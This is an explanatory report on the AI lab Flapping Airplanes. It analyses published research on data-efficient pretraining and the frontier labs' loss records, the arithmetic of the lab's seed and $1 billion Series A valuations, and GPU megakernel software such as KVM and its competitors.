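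A saving depends on the recipe it is measured against, and the Stanford group's baseline was a tuned one that already repeated its text, so the results don't show that the Slowrun's methods are twice as good as Stanford's. A public contest on a single dataset also tends to produce methods that suit that dataset especially well. Even so, ensembles and heavy regularisation (weight decay and similar restraints on memorising) have now worked for more than one group.

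A newer method has raised the Slowrun figure to about 12.9 times, again with models of 1.8 billion parameters. It produces several different models from each long training run by repeatedly raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) while lowering the weight decay, then reversing both. Each model learns from the one before it, so quality improves along the chain. A final step selects which models to keep and how much weight to give each. With 56 passes over the text, the method matched a strong ensemble that had used 256 passes.

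Processing 1 billion fresh tokens takes as much compute as ten passes over 100 million. If the counts of 256 and 56 include every model's passes, the older ensemble used about 26 times the compute of a single model of the same size reading 1 billion tokens once, and the newer method used about 6 times. Training on less text still takes extra compute, but the extra amount is falling fast.

The Stanford ensemble used compute less efficiently. With 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations and unlimited text, a developer following the Chinchilla rule would train a model of about 1 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens. The Stanford group used the same compute to get the benefit of 750 million tokens. These methods only make sense when more text isn't available.

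In absolute terms, though, the amount of compute was small. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would get through it in about four days. A company with 200 million tokens of laboratory reports could easily afford that, and should consider it if no more reports exist. This supports the founders' idea that businesses with little data are badly served, but it also shows that published methods could serve some of them better without waiting for Flapping Airplanes.

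The same recipe would be much harder to apply to a leading model. The Stanford group's largest models had seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, a developer with 30 trillion tokens would need an ensemble of five models with 210 trillion parameters each. Each model would be more than 40 times the size Patel estimates for today's leading models, and would have about twice as many parameters as the brain has synapses. A large lab could use a milder version, with a few more passes over the data and somewhat stronger weight decay, but it would save less data.

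If the techniques do need a lot of compute, the companies that already have it are best placed to use them. Everything described here is public, so OpenAI or Google could adopt any of it now. Flapping Airplanes' own GPU software would make the extra compute cheaper for the lab, which may be one way its two bets fit together, but a lab with a hundred times as many chips could use the techniques without those savings.

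### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The founders estimate that humans are at least 100,000 times more data-efficient than language models. A 12.9-fold saving would reduce the low end of that estimate to about 7,800 times. It is unclear whether further improvements of the same kind could close the remaining gap.

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the savings stayed about the same. This is encouraging, because many tricks that help small models stop helping as the models grow. For each method they fitted the curve

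loss = E + A ÷ D^α

where D is the number of tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text, and A and α describe how quickly more text helps. E came out at about 1.9 and α at about 0.23 for all the methods. Only A changed. When two methods differ only in A, the better one needs the same fraction of the text at every scale, so a fivefold saving on millions of tokens should remain a fivefold saving on trillions. For a developer who has used up the internet, that would be like finding four more internets.

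But the same curve shows that a thousandfold saving is still far off. At 200 million tokens, the ordinary recipe has a loss of 3.75, against a floor of 1.9. A method 1,000 times as data-efficient would have to match the loss that the ordinary recipe reaches with 200 billion tokens, which, by the curve, is about 2.3. The lowest loss the Stanford group could hope for, with infinitely many infinitely large models, was 3.17. The extrapolation goes well beyond the data, but no plausible error in it would bring the two figures close together.

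Better tuning has raised the gain in data efficiency from about 2 times to about 13, and will probably raise it further. Reaching 1,000 would almost certainly require a method that changes α, so that the advantage grows with the amount of text, or a method outside this framework. The founders would say this is why they want to replace the loss function or gradient descent instead of adding another model to the ensemble. They may be right that researchers have to look there, but no public experiment has yet found such a method.

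### Better text

Developers can also choose their text more carefully. Patel and Han tried to measure how much this had contributed to progress in pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public dataset. They then trained small models using recipes and datasets from different years, such as an old recipe with new text, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

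Six years of improvements to datasets helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while improvements to recipes over the same period helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could get either without the other. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that had received enough votes on Reddit. By 2025, developers were starting from scrapes of the whole internet and using trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

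Improving the text gained three times as much as improving the models, but this is only weak evidence against a lab that wants to change how models learn, because the recipes in the study came from developers who had plenty of text and were trying to save compute. Patel and Han also think their figures understate the value of model research, much of which went into making very large training runs possible. Filtering probably helps small models most, because they have so little capacity to spare for low-quality text.

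The result makes a shortage of text look more serious. Patel and Han note that if better and bigger datasets drove most of the progress, it could stall once developers have collected and filtered everything, though they say they have no particular reason to expect this. Too much filtering also brings back the problem of repetition, since a developer who keeps only the best pages has to train on them dozens of times. Synthetic data could be a way around the shortage. The large labs use a lot of it, but Patel and Han didn't test whether it works as well as new human text, and the labs that know haven't disclosed the answer.

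### The large labs' falling loss

In late November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to persuade AI developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and admitted that the numbers would help competitors. The losses are also the best public record of whether pretraining at a leading lab has stopped improving.

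The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of probabilities, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37% chance and the later model 47%. (Code is repetitive, so these losses are much lower than Stanford's on web text, and the two can't be compared.)

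METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out a model OpenAI has kept internal. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes less than a year at the new one. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

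Pretraining at OpenAI sped up in February 2026, although the internet hadn't suddenly grown. This may not refute Cahn's claim that data is holding AI back, but it does show that any shortage of text has not stopped one of the largest labs from improving its models quickly. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also shows the loss falling over time.

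The records don't show how OpenAI and Anthropic did it. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute along the bottom instead of dates. Measuring data efficiency would also require knowing how much text each model used, how much of it was synthetic and how many times the model was trained on it. OpenAI's chart would look the same whether the company had lowered its loss by training a bigger model on the same text, by buying or generating more text, or by finding a method that lets a model learn more from each token. The mixture of text also matters. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something developers tune, and a model trained on more code would do better on a test made of code.

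The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI was widely known to have struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years. The bend in METR's chart lines up with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and finally used its accumulated computing power, all within a few months. This would mean it was catching up, and the pace might not last. This seems to me the most natural reading of the timing, though it is a guess from outside the company.

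There are also doubts about the chart itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss even if the model is just as good. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in the middle years and made the later acceleration look sharper. OpenAI also admits that the held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 does seem too large for tokenizers alone to explain.

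The years of slow progress in pretraining may matter more to Flapping Airplanes than the years of fast progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Yet its models became much more capable over that time, thanks to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. So even if a shortage of text slowed pretraining in those years, it didn't slow AI very much. An investor who backed a data-efficiency lab in 2023 because they expected the large labs to get stuck would have been disappointed.

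They may soon have competition on data efficiency as well. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a large number of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, overfeed.news reports. Automated researchers would have an obvious target in better ways to learn from limited text, because an experiment on 100 million tokens takes little compute and the loss gives a clear score.

However, OpenAI measured its progress on code, which is about the most favourable subject for this. Programmers have published huge amounts of it, and a computer can generate more and automatically check whether it runs. A drug company with 300 experimental results has neither advantage. The loss records are good evidence against a general data shortage severe enough to stop the large labs, but they are almost no evidence of whether a model could learn from that company's 300 experiments.

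## July to October 2026: the Series A, its terms and the new emphasis on chips

Forbes reported on 31 July that Flapping Airplanes was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a $5 billion valuation, more than three times the January figure. The lab was about eight months old and doesn't appear to have published anything on data efficiency by then, so either the founders had shown investors something in private or investors had become willing to pay more for the same people and idea.

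Investors had money to spend. Three days after the Forbes story, Dina (2026) reported in *Index Ventures raises $2bn to bet harder on AI* that the firm had raised $2 billion, taking its total to $3.5 billion. Venture firms mostly invest other people's money and normally have a few years to do it. A firm that has just raised $2 billion for AI can't easily stop investing just because prices look high, and a lab that can take hundreds of millions of dollars at once is a convenient place to invest.

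By 21 October the round had grown from hundreds of millions of dollars to $1 billion, and the valuation had risen 20%, from $5 billion to $6 billion, though the share price may not have changed. If the $5 billion in July was a pre-money valuation, adding $1 billion of cash gives a post-money valuation of exactly $6 billion. In that case, strong demand would have led the company to sell more shares at the price it was already discussing, and the founders would have given up more ownership to raise the extra cash. The new investors would have received 16.7% of the company for $1 billion, compared with 9.1% for $500 million.

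### Before or after the new money

Bipsiq's *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion in Series A at $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) gives the $6 billion as post-money. Bipsiq is a small site that collects fundraising news, and the label could easily be an assumption. The neat fit with the July talks is somewhat better evidence, though it depends on Forbes's figure being pre-money, which is also uncertain. Post-money is the likelier reading, but it is worth seeing how much changes if it is wrong:

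| | $6 billion is post-money | $6 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new cash | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Value after the new cash | $6 billion | $7 billion |
| New shares as a fraction of the company | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| October share price, if January's $1.5 billion was post-money | 3.3 times January's | 4 times January's |
| October share price, if January's $1.5 billion was pre-money | 3.0 times January's | 3.6 times January's |

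Headlines reported that the valuation had quadrupled, which is correct if both figures are of the same kind. But the value of a shareholder's existing shares quadrupled in only one of the four cases. In the others, some of the increase is new cash. For example, a company worth $1.5 billion could double its post-money valuation by selling another $1.5 billion of shares at an unchanged price, without making its shareholders any richer.

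The gain on a share is the company's value just before the October investment divided by its value just after the January one. On the most likely reading of the valuations, that is $5 billion ÷ $1.5 billion, or 3.3 times. The new shares issued in October would have reduced the January investors' stake from 12% to 10%, which would be worth $600 million, compared with the $180 million they had paid.

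Even 3.3 times is probably a little high, because the calculation leaves out any new shares the company created for employees. Startups often set some aside when they raise money, and investors usually insist that these shares dilute only the existing shareholders. If Flapping Airplanes reserved 5% of the enlarged company for future staff, the older shares would make up 78.3% of it and be worth $4.7 billion. Each would be worth 3.1 times its January price.

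Rojas (2026) argues in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* that venture firms no longer base valuations on current products or revenue. That explains how a lab with nothing to sell can be worth billions, but not why its valuation has risen since January, when it also had nothing to sell. The company's private results, its plans or the amount investors wanted to put into AI labs must have changed.

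The Series A investors may also be protected if the company sells for less than its valuation. The terms of their shares aren't public, but if they are the usual preferred shares, the investors can choose in a sale between getting their $1 billion back and taking their percentage of the proceeds. If Flapping Airplanes sold for $3 billion, half its valuation, their 16.7% would come to $500 million, so they would take the $1 billion instead. They would profit only if the company sold for more than $6 billion, and would lose money only if it sold for less than about $1.2 billion, the total invested over both rounds. Founders and employees, who usually hold ordinary shares, would bear most of the loss in a sale between those two prices.

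This protection is worth less at a research lab than at most companies. If the lab spends its money on rented computers and the research fails, a buyer would get only some software and a team that is free to leave. Large AI companies pay a great deal for good researchers, though, so a sale that returned the investors' money is plausible.

On these figures, investors in the two rounds together own about 27% of the company. The founders and staff would hold nearly all the rest, unless outsiders bought shares in an earlier deal. That should make it easier for them to continue research that takes years, although investors often negotiate board seats and vetoes that matter more than the size of their stake.

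### The investors

Lux Capital and Kleiner Perkins probably first invested in the company in October. Neither EconoTimes nor GV names them among the January investors, though small investors in a seed round often go unnamed.

| Investor | January seed round | October Series A |
|---|---|---|
| Index Ventures | co-led, by its own account | co-led |
| Lux Capital | not named | co-led |
| Sequoia Capital | co-led | took part |
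| GV | co-led | took part |
| Kleiner Perkins | not named | took part |
| Menlo Ventures | took part | not named |
| Nvidia | not named | an investor by October, date unclear |

Lux, one of the two leads, was probably a new investor, which matters because an existing shareholder benefits on paper from a high price in the next round. If Index had put $50 million into the seed round, for instance, the October price would have let it report a holding worth about $167 million to its own backers. Lux agreed to the same price although, as far as outsiders know, it had no earlier holding to mark up. Index had watched the company from the inside for nine months and chose to invest more. Together, the two decisions support the price better than either would alone, but they don't show outsiders what the firms saw.

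Sequoia and GV's participation is harder to interpret because the firms haven't disclosed how much each invested. They could have made large new investments or bought only enough shares to keep their percentages from falling, which early investors often have the right to do. An investor with 3% of the company after January would have needed to buy 3% of the new shares, for $30 million, to stay at 3%. That is a substantial sum, but most venture firms would find it embarrassing to refuse when a company's price has tripled.

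Stanciuc describes Nvidia as an investor but doesn't list it among the firms in the October round. Nvidia might have invested in January without publicity, invested between January and October, or put a small amount into the Series A. It now owns part of a company that is writing a replacement for some of Nvidia's own software.

Nvidia has reasons to want this. Software that gets more work out of its chips makes them better value than a competitor's, and while customers are short of chips, greater efficiency is unlikely to reduce Nvidia's sales much. A lab that spends most of its money on computing will also return some of Nvidia's investment as revenue, either directly or through cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips. The risk to Nvidia is that the same skills could help its rivals by making it easier for customers to switch. A small stake is a cheap way to stay on good terms with people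 who have those skills. *ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ben Spector's old research group at Stanford had already written similar software for AMD's and Apple's chips.

### What $1 billion buys

The lab had 11 people in January, and Rojas puts the number in October at "a couple dozen". If that means 24, the company's valuation rose from $136 million per person to $250 million even as the staff doubled. If each of the 24 cost $1 million a year, the Series A would cover them for more than 40 years. To spend it sooner, the company will have to hire a lot more people or put most of the money into compute.

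It will probably do both, but compute is the likelier destination for the bulk of it, as it was for the seed money. The price of renting a GPU depends on the model of chip, the length of the contract and how scarce chips are at the time. The next table uses three round prices as illustrations and assumes that the lab spends the whole $1 billion on rent, so it gives an upper limit for each price:

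| Price per GPU per hour | GPU-hours | GPUs running for one year | GPUs running for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 500 million | 57,000 | 19,000 |
| $3 | 333 million | 38,000 | 12,700 |
| $5 | 200 million | 23,000 | 7,600 |

At the middle price, each of the two dozen people could have more than 500 GPUs for three years. The total would still be far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that a16z says go into a typical training run for a leading model.

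The comparison with individual experiments is more informative. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as assumed before, and costs $3 an hour, the largest ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained at Stanford, on 200 million tokens, would cost about $270. The lab could run a million experiments of that size and still have most of its $1 billion, so this kind of research on small models does not require a round that large.

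The whole $1 billion would pay for about 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train one model of 2 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for today's leading models, would cost more than six times as much to train by the same rule. The lab therefore can't expect to beat the large companies by training the same kind of model in the same way, and its founders have never proposed doing so.

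The money is best suited to experiments of intermediate size. Training a model of 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens would cost about $10 million, and the lab could afford dozens of such runs over several years. These runs could show whether a method that looks good on a tiny model still works on one more than a hundred times larger. Most academic groups can't afford that test, and the founders' methods will need to pass it before many customers take them seriously. If those methods train on the same text many times, as the best published ones do, each run will cost several times more and the lab will be able to do fewer.

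So there is a sensible research programme that costs about $1 billion, which makes the size of the round less strange for a company with so few employees. It doesn't explain why investors valued the rest of the company at $5 billion.

### From data to chips

In January the case for the lab was about data, which Cahn considered scarcer than compute, and had little to do with faster chips. By October, Asher Spector was telling Bloomberg that chips would run short as well as data. In announcing the round, the company described "new primitives for GPUs". Primitives are the basic operations from which programmers build everything else, so the phrase implies an ambition to replace the foundations of GPU software rather than tune existing code. Index Ventures titled its post announcing the deal *Toward More Efficient AI*, and according to EconoTimes, the firm sees the company's work as an effort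 to make AI computing more efficient. EconoTimes itself describes the company as developing software to coordinate work across GPUs and doesn't mention data efficiency.

Sequoia's page still carries the older description of the company as "devoted to solving the data efficiency problem", although venture firms don't update such pages very often. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg interview also puts training on less data and computing power first, and getting more out of the chips second.

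One could read the new message as a change of direction. Learning from far less data may take five to ten years, if it works at all, while better GPU software can show a measurable result within months. A lab that had found the first problem harder than it hoped, or whose investors wanted concrete results, would have an obvious reason to emphasise the second. It would also be returning to what at least one of its founders does best. Ben Spector co-wrote *ParallelKittens*, a Stanford project on getting groups of GPUs to work together efficiently, which came out in November 2025, around the time he was starting the company. *ParallelKittens* describes the project as the latest of several years' work on making AI more efficient.

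That date is also evidence against a sudden pivot to GPUs in the summer of 2026 after a first plan failed. The founders had the expertise from the beginning and chose to build their January pitch around something else.

On the other reading, the software is a tool for the same research. The best published methods for training on less data use more compute, so a lab working on data efficiency is likely to be short of computing power. Every improvement in its software lets it run more experiments for the same money.

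Nvidia and the big AI companies have spent years making ordinary training run fast, but unusual methods get little benefit from that work. Suppose a researcher at the lab invents a replacement for gradient descent that needs half as many steps, but each step takes four times as long because nobody has written good GPU code for it. The new method would take twice as long as the old one and look like a failure. A lab that wants to try "really radically different things" needs to write fast code for strange algorithms, or it will keep rejecting ideas only because their code is slow.

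The founders' description of the software fits both readings. According to EconoTimes, they say that one program can handle training, inference (running a trained model to get answers) and other computing work. Inference is useful to customers, but researchers need it too. The Stanford group used it when it had an ensemble generate new text to train a smaller model, and any lab that does reinforcement learning uses it as well.

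Spector told Bloomberg that the company eventually plans to sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies to use. The tool reading doesn't easily explain that. The January plan was aimed at businesses with too little data and offered little to a business that already runs a working model millions of times a day. Such a business is an ideal customer for the October plan.

The most likely explanation is that the lab began the software for its own use, or at least would have needed it anyway, and came to see it as a second business. This wouldn't require a change in its research. The company now has two ways to succeed, and the software business doesn't depend on anyone learning how to train a model on less text. That would reasonably matter to an investor deciding whether to value the company at $1.5 billion or $5 billion.

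### Revenue, eventually

Spector's plan is vague about what the company would sell. The company could license the software to firms that own GPUs, rent out computing time on chips that run it, or use it to offer its own models at lower prices. Licensing would need the least capital, while renting out computing time would mean competing with cloud companies that have far more chips.

It is also in tension with the founders' decision in January to delay taking on customers and concentrate on research. A customer that runs its business on GPU software will want bugs fixed at once, support for each new generation of chips and help whenever its own models behave oddly. Two dozen people can't do much of this while also looking for a replacement for gradient descent.

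With $1 billion, the founders can wait, and "eventually" may mean years. They could also hire a separate team to deal with customers. Many research companies have tried this, and the team that brings in money usually gains influence over everyone else's work. Ben Spector, whom Index identifies as chief executive in an interview it published after the round, will have to manage this. His brother's comments to Bloomberg suggest that the chip software will reach the market first, since he could already give a figure for what customers might gain from it. Nobody at the company has offered a comparable figure for a model trained on less data.

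## The GPU software behind the round, from Stanford in 2025 to November 2026

Flapping Airplanes calls its GPU software the Kittens Virtual Machine, or KVM, and has demonstrated it by running a model's training computations while playing the video game Doom. The lab gave no benchmarks when it announced the round and doesn't appear to have released any since. The research that Ben Spector and others published at Stanford in 2025 is the best guide to how KVM probably works. Other groups have since built similar software, some of it based directly on the Stanford design, and have published benchmarks.

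### Why GPUs sit idle

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 132 small processors that work in parallel. Each has a little fast memory, and all of them share the chip's main memory, which is far larger and slower. To produce each token, the chip copies every parameter of the model from main memory into fast memory, overwriting the ones it has already used. It has to reload them for the next token because the whole model doesn't fit in fast memory. Meta's small open model Llama 3.2 1B takes up 2.48 gigabytes, and the 132 processors together have about 28 megabytes of fast memory available, roughly 1% of that.

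When a model is answering a single user, loading its parameters takes longer than the arithmetic. Generating a token therefore takes about as long as loading the parameters, and any pause in loading wastes time. Conventional software runs the model as roughly a hundred kernels per token, one after another, which interrupts loading between kernels. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, a May 2025 post by Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, explained these delays.

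Some time is lost waiting for the slowest processors. A kernel can't start until every processor has finished the previous one, and the work rarely divides evenly. Nvidia's newer B200 chip has 148 processors. If a kernel has 512 pieces of work, three full rounds complete 444 of them, and in the fourth round 68 processors are busy while 80 are idle.

Starting a kernel also takes time, about 2.1 microseconds on an H100, or 1.3 with an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of kernels and replays it. The new kernel then has to wait for its first parameters to load, because it couldn't start loading them while the old one was running.

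These delays are tiny, but so is the time a token should take. Llama 3.2 1B has 1.24 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, and an H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its main memory:

minimum time per token = 2.48 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.74 milliseconds

That is about 1,350 tokens a second. Suppose the software runs seven kernels in each of the model's 16 layers and loses 5 microseconds at each one, which the Stanford group considered optimistic. The losses add up to 7 × 16 × 5 = 560 microseconds, so each token takes 1.30 milliseconds instead of 0.74, and the speed drops to about 770 tokens a second. The group found that two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, did even worse, using at most half of the available memory speed.

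### The Stanford megakernel

The group solved this by putting the whole model into one kernel, which starts once on every processor and doesn't have to stop until the token is finished.

The core of this megakernel is an interpreter, a small program on each processor that carries out a list of instructions in order. Each instruction is a piece of work that a conventional kernel would give to one processor, such as multiplying one block of numbers by another. Seven types of instruction cover everything Llama 3.2 1B does. Ordinary Python code writes each processor's list in advance, and the same list works for hundreds of tokens.

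To load parameters without pauses, the interpreter starts loading them for the next instruction while the current one is finishing. This requires free memory, so the group divided most of each processor's fast memory into 13 pages of 16 kilobytes. An instruction requests the pages it needs from the interpreter and releases each one when finished with it. The interpreter passes released pages straight to the next instruction, which can begin loading at once.

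Conventional kernels waste time by stopping completely between steps, but those stops guarantee that each step's inputs are ready. A megakernel needs another way to guarantee this, so the group used counters in main memory. Every counter starts at zero, an instruction adds one when it finishes, and a later instruction waits until the counter for its inputs reaches a set number. Each instruction therefore waits only for the results it needs. In one of the model's largest steps, the group split the intermediate result into four parts with a counter for each, so the next step could start on one part before the others were ready.

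The megakernel reached 78% of the H100's memory speed, or about 0.95 milliseconds per token (1,050 tokens a second). It ran more than 1.5 times as fast as SGLang and almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM. Even a perfect kernel would be only 1.28 times as fast as the megakernel (1 ÷ 0.78). To go beyond that speed, a developer can store each parameter in fewer bytes or produce several tokens at once.

On the B200, whose memory is faster, the megakernel needed about 600 microseconds per token, against a theoretical minimum of about 333. The group had largely solved the problem it set out to solve, since waiting for parameters took up only 30 of the 600 microseconds. The largest share, 250 microseconds, went to passing intermediate results between instructions through main memory, so the next problem was the overhead of dividing the work into so many instructions.

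A megakernel helps most when a single user runs a small model. When a server answers many users at once, it loads the parameters once for all of them, each kernel has more work to do, and the gaps between kernels matter less. In September 2025, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues applied the same design to a 70-billion-parameter model with many users in *We Bought the Whole GPU*. Their system processed 23,468 tokens a second, 22% more than SGLang's 19,170. In November, Sul and colleagues reported that ParallelKittens could turn a kernel for one GPU into a kernel for several with fewer than 50 extra lines of code, while matching the best hand-written alternatives.

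### From a megakernel to a virtual machine

A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a computer with its own instruction set. The 2025 interpreter was already close to one, but its instructions were made for Llama. In the September post, Spector and colleagues wrote that designing a new instruction set for every model was very complex, as was debugging synchronization between GPUs. They wanted a more general instruction set, which they thought might make megakernels practical for training as well as inference.

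KVM appears to implement that plan. The founders describe it as a kernel that starts once and keeps running, has its own instruction set, and can pack several unrelated workloads onto the same chip. Its name follows ThunderKittens, the Stanford group's toolkit for writing kernels.

Packing two jobs onto a GPU could in principle finish them in much less time than running one after the other, because different kinds of work use different parts of the chip. Generating text for one user keeps the memory busy and leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, while training on large batches of text does the reverse.

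The September megakernel gives some idea of how much packing can gain, although it only mixed steps of the same model. Its processors took instructions from a single shared queue, so one could do arithmetic while another exchanged data with other GPUs. When the group stopped mixing the steps, throughput fell by 6.4% with the largest batch of text and did not fall with a batch a quarter of the size. Unrelated workloads might gain more, since they don't have to wait for each other's results, but they might also slow each other down by competing for memory.

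There is less public evidence for KVM. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026), by an engineer at Meta who works on Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, describes a megakernel framework that ran efficient forward and backward passes while also playing Doom. In the forward pass a model makes its predictions, and in the backward pass the training program works out how to adjust each parameter. The Stanford megakernels for Llama only did forward passes, so adding the backward pass is progress towards the goal the group set in September 2025.

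Running Doom shows that KVM's instruction set is fairly general, because following a game's rules, reacting to a player and drawing pictures have little in common with multiplying large blocks of numbers. It is a weaker test of speed, since Doom ran on home computers in 1993 and needs almost none of a modern GPU's power. Fitting it in beside a training run doesn't show that KVM could fit two demanding workloads together.

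The demonstration supports the claim that one kernel can run training computations and something quite different at the same time. The claim that this makes AI cheaper is still unsupported. To support it, the lab would need to publish the speed of a training run under KVM, the speed of the same run with the best conventional software, and how much the KVM run slows when a second heavy workload shares the chip. It would also need to run these tests on many GPUs, because that is how companies train large models.

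A general instruction set may also be slower than a specialised one. The Stanford group got its speed partly by combining several operations into a single instruction designed for Llama. General instructions have to be simpler, so a model needs more of them, and each extra one adds to the time spent passing results along, which already took the most time on the B200. The lab may have found a way around this. If it hasn't, KVM could be slower than a custom megakernel on any one model but still useful to researchers who change their models every day.

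That describes Flapping Airplanes itself, which needs fast code for unusual algorithms. If its researchers can build a new algorithm from existing instructions, they can find out within hours whether it works. The time saved might well make KVM worth the effort of building it, even before the lab sells it to anyone.

Barber thinks the demonstration helped the company raise its $1 billion. The investors may also have seen private benchmarks, which would be a much better reason to invest. Barber adds that someone quickly posted an open-source imitation, "because every idea is now a prompt away". Copying a demonstration is easier than copying software that others can rely on, but the imitation means the idea alone won't protect the lab for long.

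### The competition in 2026

Other groups have turned megakernels from a research project into working products. Their results show what KVM has to beat.

The Stanford group wrote its megakernels by hand, which took a lot of expertise. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented a compiler that produces them automatically. A developer adds a few lines to a model written in PyTorch, the usual framework for AI research, and the compiler breaks the model into small tasks for individual processors. It split one 8-billion-parameter model into 13,867 tasks. The work comes mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, with co-authors at Nvidia, and appeared in July at OSDI, a leading conference on computer systems.

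Cheng and colleagues tested five models on three generations of Nvidia chips and compared MPK with whichever of vLLM and SGLang was faster. MPK was 1 to 1.7 times as fast, with smaller gains on larger models. With one user on an H100, it was 1.6 times as fast on a 0.6-billion-parameter model but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each kernel runs longer in a larger model, so the gaps between kernels take up less of the total time. On an older chip, the A100, MPK cut the time per token for the 8-billion-parameter model from 14.5 to 12.5 milliseconds, where the minimum possible is about 10. The conventional software already ran at 69% of the maximum possible speed, which left less room for a megakernel to improve on it.

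This pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants to sell megakernels to companies with big models. But a very large model runs on many GPUs, which waste time differently, by waiting for data from each other. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, by Sul, Brown and colleagues, addressed that problem in August 2026 for Cursor, which trains its own coding model, Composer.

Composer is a mixture of experts, a kind of model that contains hundreds of small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Cursor spreads these experts over the 72 GPUs in a rack, so tokens have to travel between chips. This part of the model could take up more than half of the training time. Mixture-of-Kittens handles both its computation and its communication in one kernel, so processors can work on the tokens that have arrived while tokens from other GPUs are still on their way. To get tokens to the experts, each GPU fetches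 them from the other chips instead of waiting for those chips to send them and report that they have finished. This cut the delay from signalling between GPUs from 103 to 18 microseconds.

For this part of the model alone, the forward pass ran up to 2.37 times as fast as with the best public alternative. In a test on 512 GPUs, the whole training run was 1.41 times as fast as with Cursor's previous software. The second gain is smaller because the rest of the training run didn't change. Cursor now uses the kernel across tens of thousands of GPUs.

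In September, the Canadian AI company Cohere released a complete server built around a megakernel, described in *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026). North Mini Code has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. With one user on an H100, the server produced 292 tokens a second, 1.58 times vLLM's 185. It reached 62% of the chip's limit, compared with 39% for vLLM. On real questions, with eight requests at a time, it was 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast as vLLM.

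Cohere took the interpreter and the counters from the Stanford design but abandoned the memory pages, which caused a steady stream of bugs and took more time than they saved. It found megakernels much easier to write than they are reputed to be, and published its own as a single file of code with directions for making another. Its engineers found that the order of the instructions matters almost as much as the instructions themselves. One plausible-looking order was 19% slower than the best, and they couldn't fully explain why. The server still handles at most eight requests at once, and it stops generating text whenever it has to read a new prompt.

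Together AI, which runs open models for customers and rents out GPUs, reported in November that it had used AI agents to rewrite the kernels for Llama 3.2 1B. According to its *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, the new kernels produce 2,118 tokens a second on a B200, 28% more than the 1,649 from hand-written megakernels.

| System | Date | Workload | Baseline | Speed relative to baseline |
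|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Spector and colleagues | May 2025 | Inference, 1 billion parameters, one user | SGLang | over 1.5 times |
| Stanford, Spector and colleagues | September 2025 | Inference, 70 billion parameters, many users | SGLang | 1.22 times |
| MPK, Cheng and colleagues | July 2026 | Inference, 0.6 to 30 billion parameters | Faster of vLLM and SGLang | 1.0 to 1.7 times |
| Mixture-of-Kittens, Sul and colleagues | August 2026 | Training of Composer, 512 GPUs | Cursor's earlier software | 1.41 times |
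| North Mini Code server, Cohere | September 2026 | Inference, 30 billion parameters, eight requests | vLLM | 1.25 to 1.41 times |
| KVM, Flapping Airplanes | October 2026 | Training computations and Doom | None published | None published |
| Together Compiler, Together AI | November 2026 | Inference, 1 billion parameters | Hand-written megakernels | 1.28 times |

The last column can't be used to rank the systems, because almost every row has a different baseline. Cohere, Cursor and Together AI are also reporting on their own products, and each chose its own measures and baselines. Cursor's figure of 1.41 times is relative to software that nobody else can run. Cursor and Cohere have published their code, so an engineer with the right chips can test much of what they say, but nobody outside Flapping Airplanes can do the same for KVM.

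### When AI agents write the kernels

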